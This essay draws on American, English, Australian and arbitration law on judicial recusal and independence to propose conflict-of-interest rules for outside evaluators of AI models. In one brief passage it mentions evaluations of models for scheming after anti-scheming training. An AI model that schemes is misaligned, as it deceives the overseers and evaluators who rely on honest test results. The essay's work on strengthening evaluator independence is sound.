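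In 2002 a West Virginia jury ordered the coal company A. T. Massey to pay $50 million to a smaller operator, Hugh Caperton, and his companies. Before the appeal reached the state's highest court, one of its justices came up for re-election. Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, backed the challenger, Brent Benjamin. Blankenship gave the legal maximum of $1,000 to Benjamin's campaign and almost $2.5 million to an outside group that supported Benjamin, and spent just over $500,000 on advertisements and letters. This was more than all of Benjamin's other supporters spent combined, and three times what Benjamin's own committee spent. Benjamin won with 53.3% of the vote.

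Caperton asked Benjamin three times to withdraw, and he refused each time. The court overturned the $50 million award by three votes to two, then reheard the case and overturned the award again by the same margin, with Benjamin in the majority both times. Two other justices withdrew from the rehearing. One did so after photographs appeared of him on holiday with Blankenship on the French Riviera, and the other had publicly criticised Blankenship's part in the election.

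The US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Caperton. Kennedy, writing for the majority, accepted that Benjamin had searched his conscience and found no bias. But judges can misread their own motives, and nobody else can verify what they find. The Constitution therefore requires recusal when the probability of actual bias "is too high to be constitutionally tolerable". A court estimates that probability for an average judge in the same position, using "a realistic appraisal of psychological tendencies and human weakness".

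To apply this to an election, the majority compared Blankenship's spending with total contributions to the campaign and total spending on the election, and considered the apparent effect of his spending on the result. Caperton did not have to prove that the money had won Benjamin the seat. The majority also considered timing, because Blankenship spent the money when he knew that the appeal was coming. It compared the situation to judging one's own case, saying that similar fears arise when "a man chooses the judge in his own cause" without the other side's consent.

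Chief Justice John Roberts objected that nobody could predict what this standard would require, and put 40 numbered questions to the majority. He asked how much money is too much, whether the probability of bias fades with time, and whether a close friendship now counts as well. He also asked what happens if the supporter is a trade association with many members, or if the judge has often voted against the supporter. Roberts feared that a flood of accusations would damage confidence in judges more than an occasional failure to withdraw. He cited a 1989 decision on double punishment that the Court had also meant for rare cases but abandoned eight years later as unworkable. Justice Antonin Scalia predicted that lawyers would use the new claim as a tactic.

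Roberts also doubted the majority's account of the facts. He noted that Benjamin had no control over nearly all of Blankenship's spending, that a group supporting the other candidate had spent about $2 million, and that this candidate had harmed his own campaign with a bizarre speech.

The complaint about predictability is fair. The majority named factors to compare but set no thresholds, and its main reassurance was that the case was extreme. It also pointed out that nearly every state had a stricter code of conduct, so few disputes would reach the Constitution. A list with numbers would satisfy Roberts, but someone drafting one in 2003 probably would not have foreseen a litigant who helps to elect a judge through an outside group. This is a reason to have both a list for the ties that drafters can foresee and a general test for the rest.

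*Caperton* is the nearest American precedent to a lab that selects its own evaluator. Blankenship only improved one candidate's chances in a public election, whereas a lab can pick its evaluator outright. The other side in a court case can also object to the judge, while the people a dangerous model may harm have no say in the choice of evaluator. The comparison is imperfect because an evaluator gives advice rather than a binding judgment, and a lab may choose an evaluator for its skill. But a lab that drops critical evaluators and rehires friendly ones is still choosing who judges it based on the verdict it expects.

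### Judging one's own earlier decision

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016) applied the same reasoning to a judge with no money at stake. Ronald Castille, Philadelphia's district attorney in the 1980s, wrote a one-line approval of a prosecutor's request to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Almost three decades later, a lower court halted the execution after finding that the prosecution had suppressed evidence. The state appealed to the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, where Castille was by then chief justice. He refused to withdraw, and the court reinstated the death sentence.

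The Court held, by five to three, that a judge may not sit if they earlier had "significant, personal involvement as a prosecutor in a critical decision" in the defendant's case. "Bias is easy to attribute to others and difficult to discern in oneself," Kennedy wrote for the majority. Such a judge might be so attached to the earlier decision that they would try, perhaps without realising it, to avoid appearing to have been wrong. They might also trust their own memory of the case over the arguments in court. Neither the passage of 30 years nor the involvement of other prosecutors removed the risk. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* describes the rule as new but narrow.

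Castille's vote did not change the outcome, because the Pennsylvania court was unanimous, but the US Supreme Court ordered a new hearing anyway. Judges discuss cases in private, so nobody can tell how far a judge with a conflict persuaded the others, and that persuasion may be why the vote was unanimous. The same problem arises when an evaluation team writes a joint report, because taking a conflicted member's name off the report would not remove their influence on it.

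Roberts dissented again (text on FindLaw). Castille had decided in the 1980s whether to seek the death penalty, but the later appeal was about whether Williams had filed too late and whether the prosecution had hidden evidence. Castille had never considered either question, Roberts argued, so no ruling on them could prove him wrong. The majority replied that the lower court had found misconduct by one of Castille's subordinates, and that Castille would find it hard not to see this as criticism of his own leadership.

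This disagreement matters for self-review, where someone assesses work they helped to produce. Apollo Research, for example, is now assessing OpenAI's models after helping to test the company's anti-scheming training methods. Under Roberts's approach, the Apollo staff who worked on those methods could assess a new model as long as they did not have to judge the methods themselves. Under the majority's approach, the answer would depend on how important their earlier decisions were and whether a bad result would reflect on them. The majority's approach seems better, because a model that schemes after anti-scheming training would embarrass whoever helped to develop the training, even if the report never discusses the training.

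### England: from "real danger" to the informed observer

English courts developed a similar combination of rules, starting with *Dimes v Proprietors of Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the case about Lord Cottenham's canal shares. In the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, Lord Campbell explained that the ban on judging one's own cause applies whenever the judge is a party to the case or has an interest in it. The Lords set aside Cottenham's decrees even though they agreed with the result. They then upheld the original order, which a lower judge had made and Cottenham had affirmed, so the company still won.

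In *R v Sussex Justices, ex parte McCarthy* (1924), the High Court reviewed a motorcyclist's conviction for dangerous driving after a road collision. The local magistrates' clerk belonged to the law firm that was suing the motorcyclist, McCarthy, on behalf of the other driver. The clerk went out with the magistrates when they retired to consider the verdict. They did not ask for advice and the clerk gave none, but the High Court still quashed the conviction. Lord Hewart, the Lord Chief Justice, reasoned that justice "should manifestly and undoubtedly be seen to be done", a phrase lawyers have repeated ever since.

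Over the following decades, English judges disagreed about how much suspicion was enough. Some asked whether a reasonable person would suspect bias, and others whether there was a real likelihood of it. The House of Lords tried to settle the question in *R v Gough* (1993). A jury had convicted Robert Gough of conspiring with his brother to commit robbery. After the verdict, a juror realised that the brother was her next-door neighbour, and she swore that she had not made the connection during the trial. The Lords upheld the conviction. Lord Goff held that the question was whether there was a "real danger" of bias, meaning a possibility, not necessarily a probability. He saw no need to imagine a reasonable onlooker, because the court itself could play that part. The court could also rely on evidence that no onlooker would have had, such as the juror's sworn statement.

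Under *Gough*, judges decided whether they themselves saw a danger of bias in another member of the justice system. In *Webb v The Queen* (1994), the High Court of Australia declined to follow *Gough* and asked instead how matters would look to a fair-minded member of the public.

The House of Lords had to apply the older rule of automatic disqualification to one of its own decisions. In November 1998 it decided by three votes to two that Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, had no immunity from extradition. Amnesty International, a human rights organisation, had taken part in the case. Lord Hoffmann, one of the three judges in the majority, was an unpaid director and the chairman of a charity that Amnesty controlled, and had not told Pinochet's lawyers. Nobody had accused him of actual bias, but in *R v Bow Street Metropolitan Stipendiary Magistrate, ex parte Pinochet Ugarte (No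 2)* (1999), a new panel set the decision aside. It explained that a judge who is promoting a cause together with a party is automatically disqualified, even without a financial interest in the case.

Lord Browne-Wilkinson limited this concern to judges who have an active role, as a trustee or director, in a charity closely allied to a party and acting with it. Judges need not normally worry about cases involving charities they support. By that standard, giving money to an AI safety charity would not disqualify an evaluator, but sitting on the board of a group that campaigns against the lab under test probably would.

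The test for all other ties changed soon afterwards. The Human Rights Act 1998 required English courts to take account of the European Court of Human Rights, which asks whether there is an objective reason to doubt a tribunal's impartiality. The Court of Appeal compared this approach with the English one in *In re Medicaments and Related Classes of Goods (No 2)* (2000). During a long trial, an economist sitting as a lay member of a competition court had applied for a job at a consultancy where one of the directors was an expert witness in the case. She disclosed the application and tried to resolve the concern. The Court of Appeal asked whether an informed outsider who had heard her explanation would still see a danger of bias, so it did not have to decide whether she was telling the truth. It concluded that such a person would fear that she still hoped to work there. Her two colleagues also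 had to withdraw because they had already discussed the economic issues with her.

*Porter v Magill* (2001) gave the test its present form. The case concerned an auditor, so it is unusually close to AI evaluation. John Magill had investigated Westminster City Council for selling homes in marginal wards to attract Conservative voters. He announced provisional findings at a press conference and later held the council's former leader, Shirley Porter, liable for many millions of pounds. She argued that the press conference showed he had a closed mind. Lord Hope dropped the words "real danger" from the test and asked whether "the fair-minded and informed observer" would conclude that there was "a real possibility" of bias. He criticised the press conference as self-promotion, but held that an observer who considered everything Magill had done would see no such possibility. An evaluator may be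 unwise to publicise an early finding, but doing so does not make the final report biased.

The main change from *Gough* is that the court now considers how the case would look to an outside observer rather than to the court itself. A judge may believe a colleague's explanation because judges know and trust one another, but an outsider may reasonably want more. In *Helow v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2008), Lord Hope described this observer as someone who reserves judgment until they understand both sides, and who is neither complacent nor unduly suspicious. A Palestinian asylum seeker had objected to a judge who belonged to an association of Jewish lawyers, because its magazine had printed strongly anti-Palestinian articles. The Lords held that membership alone would not lead the observer to attribute the articles' views to the judge. Much the same reasoning applies to an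 evaluator who belongs to a professional network, or posts on a forum where others attack a lab.

### Australia: explain the connection

In *Ebner v Official Trustee in Bankruptcy* (2000), the High Court of Australia decided two appeals involving judges with small shareholdings. In one, a judge's family trust held several thousand shares in a bank that had a financial interest in the litigation. In the other, a judge had inherited 2,400 shares in the same bank while preparing a judgment in a case to which the bank was a party. Neither case could realistically have changed the share price. Both judges would have faced disqualification under the American statute, but the High Court found that neither had to withdraw and declined to keep a separate rule of automatic disqualification for shareholdings.

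Australian judges must step aside if a fair-minded lay observer "might reasonably apprehend" that they might not bring an impartial mind to the question. The double "might" makes this test easier to satisfy than the English one, which requires that the observer "would" see a real possibility of bias. But under *Ebner*, the objector must first identify what might lead the judge to decide the case other than on its merits, and then explain the logical connection between that and the feared departure from the merits. Simply saying that the judge has an interest is therefore not enough. The court considers whether the fear is reasonable only after the objector has completed both steps.

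If an evaluator owns $500 of shares in a lab and is checking a minor update to one of its many products, it is hard to explain how the shares would distort the result. The explanation is obvious when the lab is small and a buyer will complete its purchase of the lab only if the model passes. Identifying a tie and then explaining how it could distort the result also exposes ties that a list would miss. For example, an evaluator who needs the lab's permission for the next test can lose access by reporting a failure, and so has a reason to soften the finding.

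The drawback is that someone has to know enough to explain how the interest could affect the decision. Litigants usually learn who owns what and can argue about it in open court. An outsider reading a redacted AI evaluation may not know how large a shareholding is or how the evaluation could affect its value. The American "however small" rule avoids that argument for ties that are easy to end, such as shares.

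| Test | Trigger | What the observer is assumed to know | Must anyone show actual bias? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US list of ties, section 455(b) | A listed tie, such as any direct shareholding in a party | There is no observer; the judge must know of a financial interest | No, except under the entry for personal bias or prejudice | The judge withdraws, or in limited cases sells a shareholding discovered late |
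| US general test, section 455(a) | Reasonable doubt about impartiality | The relevant facts, including innocent explanations | No | The judge withdraws; a court may undo a final judgment after weighing three risks |
| US constitutional minimum | A probability of bias too high to tolerate in an average judge | There is no onlooker; the court appraises the circumstances itself | No | A higher court orders a new hearing, even if the judge's vote was not decisive |
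| English automatic rule, *Dimes* and *Pinochet (No 2)* | A financial interest in the outcome, or active promotion of a cause together with a party | There is no observer | No | A court sets the decision aside |
| Former English test, *Gough* | A real danger of bias | Everything the court knows, including evidence unavailable to the public | No | A court sets the decision aside |
| Current English test, *Porter v Magill* | A real possibility of bias | All the relevant facts, considered fairly and in context | No | The judge withdraws, or a higher court sets the decision aside |
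| Australian test, *Ebner* | A reasonable fear of bias, with a logical link from the interest to a departure from the merits | The relevant facts, as a fair-minded layperson would understand them | No | The judge withdraws, or a higher court sets the decision aside |

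## When a conflicted judge or arbitrator may still decide

Courts let a judge with a stake in a case sit if every possible replacement has one too, because strict recusal would leave the parties without a decision. The parties may also agree, within limits, to keep a judge whose impartiality looks doubtful. Consent matters far more in arbitration, where the parties choose and pay the arbitrator.

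### The rule of necessity

For four years in a row in the 1970s, Congress stopped or reduced cost-of-living raises for senior officials, including federal judges. Thirteen district judges sued because the Constitution forbids Congress from cutting judges' pay while they are in office. Every federal judge with life tenure, including all nine Justices, had a stake in the outcome.

Under the rule of necessity, a judge with an interest in a case must hear it if nobody else can. In *United States v. Will* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court Justices applied this rule and held that they could decide a case in which they had an interest. Chief Justice Warren Burger traced the rule to 1430, when the Chancellor of Oxford could judge a case to which he was a party because the law provided no other judge. Burger reasoned that section 455, the recusal statute, left the rule intact because Congress had assumed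 that another judge would step in. Congress also wanted to give litigants a fair forum, and they would have no forum if every judge withdrew.

The Justices then ruled partly against their own financial interest. They held that Congress could cancel a raise before it took effect, as it had in two of the years, but could not take back a raise already in effect, as it had tried to do in the other two. The government relied on the rule again about twenty years later in another dispute over judges' pay, as the Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the United States* shows.

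The rule of necessity covers only ties that every available judge shares. Nearly every outside evaluator of AI models needs a lab's permission to work, so a similar rule would let evaluators proceed despite that dependence. It would not excuse an evaluator who owns stock in the lab if a colleague without stock could run the same test. A lab could create the necessity itself by giving access to only one friendly evaluator and then pointing out that nobody else can do the work. Any exception for evaluators should therefore depend on who caused the shortage of evaluators.

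### When too few Justices remain

The U.S. Supreme Court needs a quorum of six of its nine Justices. On 19 October 2026 it had only five available for *BMG Rights Management v. Vetter*, a dispute over whether a songwriter who reclaims the rights to a song under US law regains them worldwide. The Court's *Docket for 25-1391* (2026) records that Justices Sotomayor, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson took no part. By statute, the lower court's judgment therefore stood, as it would after a tied vote.

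The four Justices gave no reasons, but Hicks (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Can’t Take up Copyright Case* that all of them have book deals with Penguin Random House, which has the same parent company as BMG. The Court had also had too few Justices to hear a case in May 2025, when five withdrew from one against that parent company. Vladeck (2026) argues in *Bonus 258* that one company is now effectively exempt from Supreme Court review in a wide range of cases. The exemption doesn't always help the company. In this case, BMG had lost in the lower courts and was seeking review.

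A court can easily work around one judge's book deal, but it can be left unable to decide a case when four judges have the same publisher. AI evaluation could face the same problem because a few funders support much of the outside testing. If a major donor's shares in a lab disqualified everyone the donor funds, several of the most capable groups might have to withdraw from the same test, and the lab's own assessment would stand by default. That is a worse outcome than in *Vetter*, where the surviving ruling came from a court rather than one of the parties.

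A watchdog group, Fix the Court, has proposed holding back the Justices' book earnings until they retire, so that they could hear cases involving their publishers. Hicks objects that the Justices would still have a financial interest in one side. Delaying a payment does little to reduce its influence on someone who knows it is coming.

### The duty to sit

The U.S. Supreme Court Justices adopted their first written code of conduct, the *Code of Conduct for Justices*, in November 2023. Under the code, a Justice is presumed impartial and "has an obligation to sit unless disqualified". The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Adopts a Code of Conduct* identifies this duty as a key difference from the code for other federal judges.

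The Justices defended the duty by pointing out that nobody can replace them. Whether eight or nine Justices take part, a party needs four votes for the Court to take its case and five to overturn a ruling, so an absent Justice has the same effect as a vote against that party. If the remaining eight split evenly, the lower court's decision stands and the country may have no uniform rule on the question.

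The code also provides that the rule of necessity "may override the rule of disqualification". An essay on SCOTUSblog argues that the Justices stretched the rule by linking it to the risk of tied votes, since courts have settled procedures for ties and no case needs all nine Justices. Jennifer Ahearn of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, called the provision "a huge thumb on the scale of not recusing" in Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Digs in on Recusal Practices Criticized as Opaque*.

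The critics have the better argument, because a tie is awkward but still ends the case. Evaluation groups will also be tempted to call an inconvenience a necessity. If one member of a ten-person team has a close friend at the lab, the team can still do the testing without that member, though it may take longer.

### Judges who rule on their own impartiality

In the lower federal courts, a party who doubts a judge's impartiality normally has to ask that same judge to withdraw. If the judge refuses, a higher court can review the decision. A Supreme Court Justice also decides alone whether to withdraw, but no higher court can correct a mistake.

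This practice is hard to reconcile with *Caperton*, the case about the coal executive who helped elect a judge. The Court reasoned there that judges can misread their own motives. In Texas, by contrast, a trial judge who declines to step aside must refer the recusal motion to another judge.

Letting colleagues decide whether a judge must step aside carries two risks. On a court of nine, a majority could change the outcome of a case by voting to exclude a dissenter. Colleagues may also be too lenient, since they will face similar motions themselves. An evaluation group can avoid both problems by giving the decision to someone who is not working on the test and does not report to those who are.

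The 2023 code left this practice alone. The Justices wrote that most of its rules were not new, and that they issued it to dispel the "misunderstanding" that they considered themselves free of ethics rules. But they made some changes to the standards that other federal judges follow:

- A brief from an outside group that supports one side never requires a Justice to withdraw.
- A Justice who would have to withdraw over shares can sell them and stay. The recusal statute allows this only after a judge has put substantial time into the case, and the code omits that condition.
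- The code leaves out the procedure by which parties in the lower courts can agree to keep a judge.

The code doesn't appoint anyone to investigate complaints, and it doesn't require Justices to explain why they withdraw or refuse to. Justice Elena Kagan did cite the code when she withdrew from a case (Ratnaswamy, 2024, *Justice Kagan Recuses from a Case*). The Brennan Center also criticised the drafters for writing that a Justice "should", rather than "shall", withdraw when people might reasonably question their impartiality.

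In January 2026, less than a week before oral argument, Justice Samuel Alito of the U.S. Supreme Court withdrew from a case involving oil companies because of his financial interest in ConocoPhillips. In February the Court announced software that compares the parties and lawyers in each case with lists from each Justice's chambers (Howe, *Supreme Court updates recusals process*). Since 16 March, the Court's *Revisions to Rules of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2026) has required parties to supply stock ticker symbols so that the software can find matches.

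A harder case for Alito was *Suncor Energy v. Boulder County*, which concerns whether oil companies can be liable under state law for their part in climate change. Watchdog groups complained in May about Alito's oil and gas shares. A Court spokeswoman replied that he had no financial interest in any party and that the Court's legal counsel had advised him that he did not have to withdraw. He withdrew anyway on 28 September, a week before the argument. The clerk's letter gave no reason (Dallas, 2026, *Justice Alito will no longer participate in climate change dispute*). According to the headline of Reason's *Justice Alito Says Recusal in Suncor Energy v. Boulder County* (2026), Alito called the recusal a "difficult judgment call".

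Software can match a shareholding to a named party, but it can't decide whether shares in other companies in the same industry create too strong an appearance of bias. Evaluators have the same difficulty with shares in a lab's competitors or suppliers. Publishing the reason for a decision would at least let others apply the same standard next time. A bill that Senator Chris Murphy reintroduced in July 2026 would require Supreme Court Justices to explain their recusals publicly and create an ethics investigations counsel (Office of Senator Chris Murphy, *Murphy Reintroduces Bill Requiring Supreme Court to Follow Code of Ethics*, 2026).

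### What the parties can waive

Under section 455(e), quoted on FindLaw, parties can waive an objection under the general appearance test only after the judge has fully disclosed the reason for doubt on the record. They can never waive a conflict listed in the statute. For example, both sides can agree to keep a judge who once shared an office with a party's lawyer, but not one who owns a single share in a party.

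A judge's withdrawal can disrupt a case that is well under way. In a price-fixing case about cement, the judge had entered more than 75 pretrial orders when several defendants discovered that his wife owned stock in seven of the 210,235 members of the class suing them (OpenJurist's *Cement Antitrust Litigation*). The judge withdrew, and the appeals court agreed that he had to. So many Justices then withdrew that the Supreme Court lacked a quorum, and the appeals court's ruling stood.

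Allowing waiver in every case would cause a different problem, because a lawyer who expects to appear before the same judge for years may not dare to refuse a request for consent. In the lower courts, the parties therefore discuss the request without the judge present. The public also has an interest in impartial courts, and the parties cannot waive that interest.

Evaluators are in a similar position to those lawyers. A small evaluation group that wants access to a lab's next model may find it hard to object when the lab proposes putting a colleague with an obvious conflict on a joint project.

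### *Commonwealth Coatings*: the undisclosed customer

An arbitrator is a private person whom the parties to a dispute appoint to decide it. Often each side names one arbitrator and those two choose a third, who chairs the panel. Courts rarely overturn the decision, even if the arbitrators misread the law. The parties accept this partly because they want someone who knows their trade, and such people often have business ties in it.

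*Commonwealth Coatings Corp. v. Continental Casualty Co.* (1968) is the US Supreme Court's main decision on business ties between an arbitrator and a party. A painting subcontractor in Puerto Rico said it was owed money for a job, and its claim went to three arbitrators. The third, who was supposed to be neutral, was an engineering consultant. The main contractor on the job had been one of his regular customers and had paid him about $12,000 over four or five years, including for work on the projects in dispute. Nobody told the subcontractor this until after the panel had ruled against it.

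The Court set the award aside by six votes to three, although the subcontractor did not accuse the consultant of actual bias and the panel had been unanimous. Justice Hugo Black reasoned that courts should guard the impartiality of arbitrators even more carefully than that of judges, because nobody can appeal an arbitrator's mistakes. He required arbitrators to disclose any dealings that might create an impression of possible bias.

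Justice Byron White joined Black's opinion but added that arbitrators need not meet the standards for judges. He wrote that a business relationship does not disqualify them if both parties know about it in advance, or if it is trivial. He expected parties to accept many such ties once they knew of them. Justice Abe Fortas, dissenting, would have upheld the award, which nobody claimed was unfair. Lower courts have since disagreed about how much White's opinion limits Black's, and so about how strong an impression of bias must be to overturn an award.

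Black's argument about appeals applies strongly to AI evaluators, because few outsiders can rerun a test on an unreleased model. White's argument applies less well, because it depends on both parties learning about the arbitrator's ties in time to reject the arbitrator.

### *Halliburton*: one arbitrator, several related cases

In *Halliburton v Chubb* (2020), the UK Supreme Court considered an arbitrator who accepted several appointments arising from one event. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, Halliburton, which had worked on the well, paid to settle claims against it. Its insurer, Chubb, refused to cover the settlement. They went to arbitration in London but could not agree on a chair, so in 2015 the High Court appointed Kenneth Rokison, one of the people Chubb had proposed.

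Later that year Chubb appointed Rokison in a separate arbitration with Transocean, which owned the rig. In 2016 he accepted a third appointment, in a claim by Transocean against a different insurer. He did not tell Halliburton about either appointment. When Halliburton found out, it asked him to resign and then asked the courts to remove him.

Overlapping appointments can give an advantage to a party involved in both cases. Chubb could learn from one case how Rokison reacted to an argument and use that in the other, while Halliburton would not know the other case existed. Each appointment also brings a fee. Lord Hodge noted that an arbitrator, unlike a judge with a secure salary, has a financial interest in being chosen again.

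The Court held that arbitrators have a legal duty to disclose facts that might reasonably raise justifiable doubts about their impartiality. They may have to disclose overlapping appointments with only one party in common, depending on the customs of the trade. In some shipping and commodity arbitrations, everyone expects the same few arbitrators to sit repeatedly. No such custom applied in Rokison's case, and he had breached the duty.

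Yet the Court unanimously refused to remove him, because by the time of the removal hearing the fair-minded and informed observer would not have seen a real possibility of bias. The law on disclosure had been unclear, the later cases were likely to end on a preliminary question with little overlap in evidence, and Rokison had answered the complaint courteously and offered to consider resigning from the later cases if they went past that question. Failing to disclose a tie can itself suggest bias but does not prove it. The Arbitration Act 2025, in force since that August, wrote the duty to disclose into statute and extended it to facts that an arbitrator ought reasonably to know.

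The Court also had to reconcile disclosure with confidentiality. An arbitrator can often reveal that another case exists and name the common party without revealing the evidence. If even this disclosure requires consent that the arbitrator cannot get, they must decline the new appointment. A similar rule would suit evaluators who work for several labs under secrecy agreements. They could disclose their clients and the dates of each engagement without describing any model, and turn down contracts that forbid this disclosure.

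### The red, orange and green lists

The International Bar Association, a global body of lawyers, sorts arbitrators' ties into lists in its Guidelines on Conflicts of Interest in International Arbitration, last revised in 2024. The guidelines are binding only if the parties adopt them, but arbitrators and courts often consult them. The test is whether a reasonable third person who knew the facts would have justifiable doubts about the arbitrator's impartiality or independence.

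| List | Examples of ties | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Non-waivable red | The arbitrator is a director or employee of a party, has a significant financial interest in a party or the outcome, or regularly advises a party for significant income | The arbitrator may not serve, even if everyone agrees |
| Waivable red | The arbitrator has advised a party on the dispute, currently advises a party, or holds shares in a privately held party | The arbitrator may serve only if all parties know the facts and expressly agree |
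| Orange | In the past three years, the arbitrator has acted as a party's lawyer or expert in an unrelated matter, or has had two or more appointments from the same party or more than three from the same law firm | The arbitrator must disclose the tie; a party that does not object within 30 days loses the objection |
| Green | The arbitrator has published a general legal opinion, holds an insignificant number of shares in a listed party, or has a social media connection with a party's lawyer | The arbitrator need not disclose the tie |

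Shareholdings can fall on any of the lists, depending on their size and whether the company is publicly listed. A material holding in a listed company, for example, is on the orange list. This is more flexible than the American "however small" rule for judges, but someone has to decide what counts as material. The orange list also includes close friendships with a party's managers or lawyers, which the American statute omits, and public statements about the case itself. General published opinions are on the green list, which fits the narrower rule for evaluators who have already publicly judged the model under test.

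The thresholds for repeat appointments would apply to much of AI evaluation. METR carried out several pieces of work at Anthropic in 2026, so it would pass the limit of two appointments in three years. It would have to disclose this work but would not be removed for it, and it has already published reports on much of it. In fields with few specialists, such as maritime arbitration, the guidelines relax even the duty to disclose if all the parties know that repeat appointments are customary. AI evaluation also has few specialists, but most readers of its reports do not know how often the same groups work for the same labs.

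### When only one side chooses

Disclosure can be enough in arbitration because the parties have opposing interests and can act on what they learn. If an arbitrator discloses past work for Chubb, its opponent, Halliburton, has a strong reason to investigate and can object before the hearing. Halliburton may still accept the arbitrator, perhaps because the work was minor or because it values the arbitrator's expertise. Each side also helps choose the panel, so neither can fill it with allies.

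These protections are weaker when one side appoints arbitrators far more often than the other. An insurer may need arbitrators every year, while a policyholder may need one only once, so an arbitrator who wants more work has a reason to please the insurer. The orange list's limits on repeat appointments address this, but they work only if arbitrators report accurately and the other side has the resources to check.

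The people at risk from a dangerous AI model have no say in who evaluates it. If an evaluator tells the lab about a friendship with one of its executives, the lab has little reason to object. If the evaluator tells the public, readers can trust the report less, but they can't replace the evaluator or order another test. Experiments also cast doubt on how well people adjust for a conflict they know about. Consent from the lab and the evaluator would therefore be a poor substitute for the consent of opposing parties in a lawsuit or arbitration. Someone who represents the people at risk would need to see the disclosure before testing begins and have the power to reject the evaluator.

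## How courts are kept independent as institutions

Recusal replaces one judge with another, so it helps only if the replacement has less of a conflict. When every judge on a court depends on the same body for pay, the replacement has the same conflict, and the rule of necessity lets a conflicted judge decide the case anyway, which gives the parties no more reason to trust the ruling. Constitutions therefore try to prevent shared conflicts by giving judges secure jobs, pay that the government cannot use against them, and control over which judge hears each case.

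### Tenure and pay

The US government is a party to many cases in the federal courts, and Congress sets the judges' salaries. Alexander Hamilton explained the danger in *The Federalist 79*, his May 1788 essay supporting the proposed Constitution: "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will". He thought permanent tenure did most for judges' independence, followed by secure pay. Some state constitutions had already promised judges permanent salaries, but legislatures had found ways around this. The drafters of the federal Constitution chose a more specific rule, the ban on pay cuts that the Supreme Court later enforced in *United States v. Will*.

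Congress may raise judges' pay but not cut it. Hamilton reasoned that a judge might serve for life, and a salary that was generous at the start could be inadequate half a century later. A president's term lasts only four years, so Congress may not change a president's pay in either direction during that time. The rule for judges stops Congress from threatening them with a pay cut, but Congress can still influence them with the prospect of a raise. A lab would have the same kind of influence over an evaluator if it guaranteed the evaluator's current access but could offer more.

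The Supreme Court of Canada set out its three conditions, on tenure, pay and administration, in *Valente v. The Queen* (1985), a case in which an Ontario judge doubted that his own court was separate enough from the government. The Supreme Court asked whether people could reasonably see that court as independent, and Beaudoin reports that it found all three conditions satisfied. According to a passage quoted in Alexi's *Is there an individual or collective aspect to judicial independence?*, independence in this sense "rests on objective conditions or guarantees". It has both an individual and an institutional side, since a judge whose own job is safe may sit in a court that the government controls in other ways.

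According to another passage from *Valente*, reproduced on the legal research service Alexi, secure tenure can last until retirement, for a fixed term or "for a specific adjudicative task", provided that the government cannot interfere arbitrarily or at its own discretion. An evaluator could have this kind of tenure for a single test if the lab had no power to end the work over early results it disliked.

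In 1997 the same court held that any pay cut for provincial judges was unconstitutional unless an independent, effective and objective commission existed to recommend changes in pay, according to vLex's *Reference Re Remuneration of Judges of the Provincial Court (P.E.I.)*. The Canadian rule is more flexible than the American one because a government short of money can still cut salaries, but it has to involve someone other than itself and the judges.

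### Choosing the judges and assigning the cases

Alexander Findlay was a British soldier who was court-martialled after holding two members of his unit at gunpoint. According to Quimbee's *Findlay v. United Kingdom*, Major General Robert Corbett brought the charges, convened the court martial and helped to appoint its five members. All five ranked below him, and some served under his direct command. An officer in Corbett's position usually had to confirm the verdict as well. According to a later judgment on BAILII, a legal database, the findings had no effect until he did so, and he could substitute a different sentence.

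The European Court of Human Rights held in 1997 that this system violated the right to an independent tribunal. In *Findlay*, the court judged independence by how a body's members are chosen, how long they serve, what protects them from outside pressure, and whether the body appears independent. Recusal could not have helped Findlay much, because Corbett could have replaced one subordinate with another.

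Parliament reformed British courts martial in 1996. In *Cooper v The United Kingdom* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights rejected the argument that no court martial could be independent. It upheld a trial in the Royal Air Force because the people who ran it were sufficiently separate from the chain of command. Judges can evidently belong to the same organisation as the prosecutor if the prosecutor has no power over them.

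Labs often have a similar combination of powers over outside evaluators. A lab chooses the evaluator, decides whether to invite it back, and may have the right to redact its report. Corbett was at least the accuser in Findlay's case, whereas the lab is the party being assessed.

Many courts assign cases to judges at random, which stops a party, or an official who favours that party, from sending a case to a sympathetic judge. Judges also have less reason to please anyone, because their verdicts do not affect which cases they receive next. Random assignment does little if the pool is small, and nothing in a courthouse with one judge, because a litigant can choose the judge by choosing where to file. Assigning evaluators at random would require several competent groups, and the lab could not have the right to reject the group drawn. Even a large pool does not help if everyone in it has the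 same stake in the result, as judges do when their court is funded by the fines it imposes.

### A fee for each conviction

In the 1920s, the mayor of any Ohio village could try people without a jury for alcohol offences committed anywhere in the county. The village of North College Hill had 1,104 residents, but its county, which included Cincinnati, had more than half a million. The village paid its detectives 15% of each fine and its prosecuting lawyer 10%. Its mayor, Pugh, collected his costs from defendants he convicted and received nothing for an acquittal.

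Mayor Pugh fined Tumey $100 for possessing liquor and earned $12 from the case. In a little over seven months, such fees brought him $696.35, or about $100 a month on top of his salary. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927). Ohio had argued that Tumey was clearly guilty and had received the lowest fine the law allowed. The Court replied that he was entitled to an impartial judge whatever the evidence against him. It accepted that some mayors would ignore $12, but held that a procedure is unconstitutional if it offers "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge" to favour the prosecution. The rule of necessity did not apply, because other judges without a stake could have heard the case.

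The Court's second reason was that Pugh, as mayor, was responsible for the village's finances, which gave him a motive to convict people and fine them heavily even if he kept none of the money. The village and the state shared more than $20,000 in fines over those months, and the village spent some of its share on improvements and repairs. When a majority of the village's voters signed a petition against the arrangement, Pugh answered that he would keep the "Liquor Court" going if the village needed the money.

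The Court limited this second reason a year later in *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928). The mayor of Xenia, another Ohio town, had fined a man $1,000 for a repeat liquor offence. Fines went into the general fund that paid the mayor's salary, but the salary was the same whether he convicted or acquitted. A city manager ran the town, and the mayor was only one of five commissioners who voted on its spending. The Court considered his connection to the money too remote to matter and let the conviction stand.

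### When the money goes to the institution

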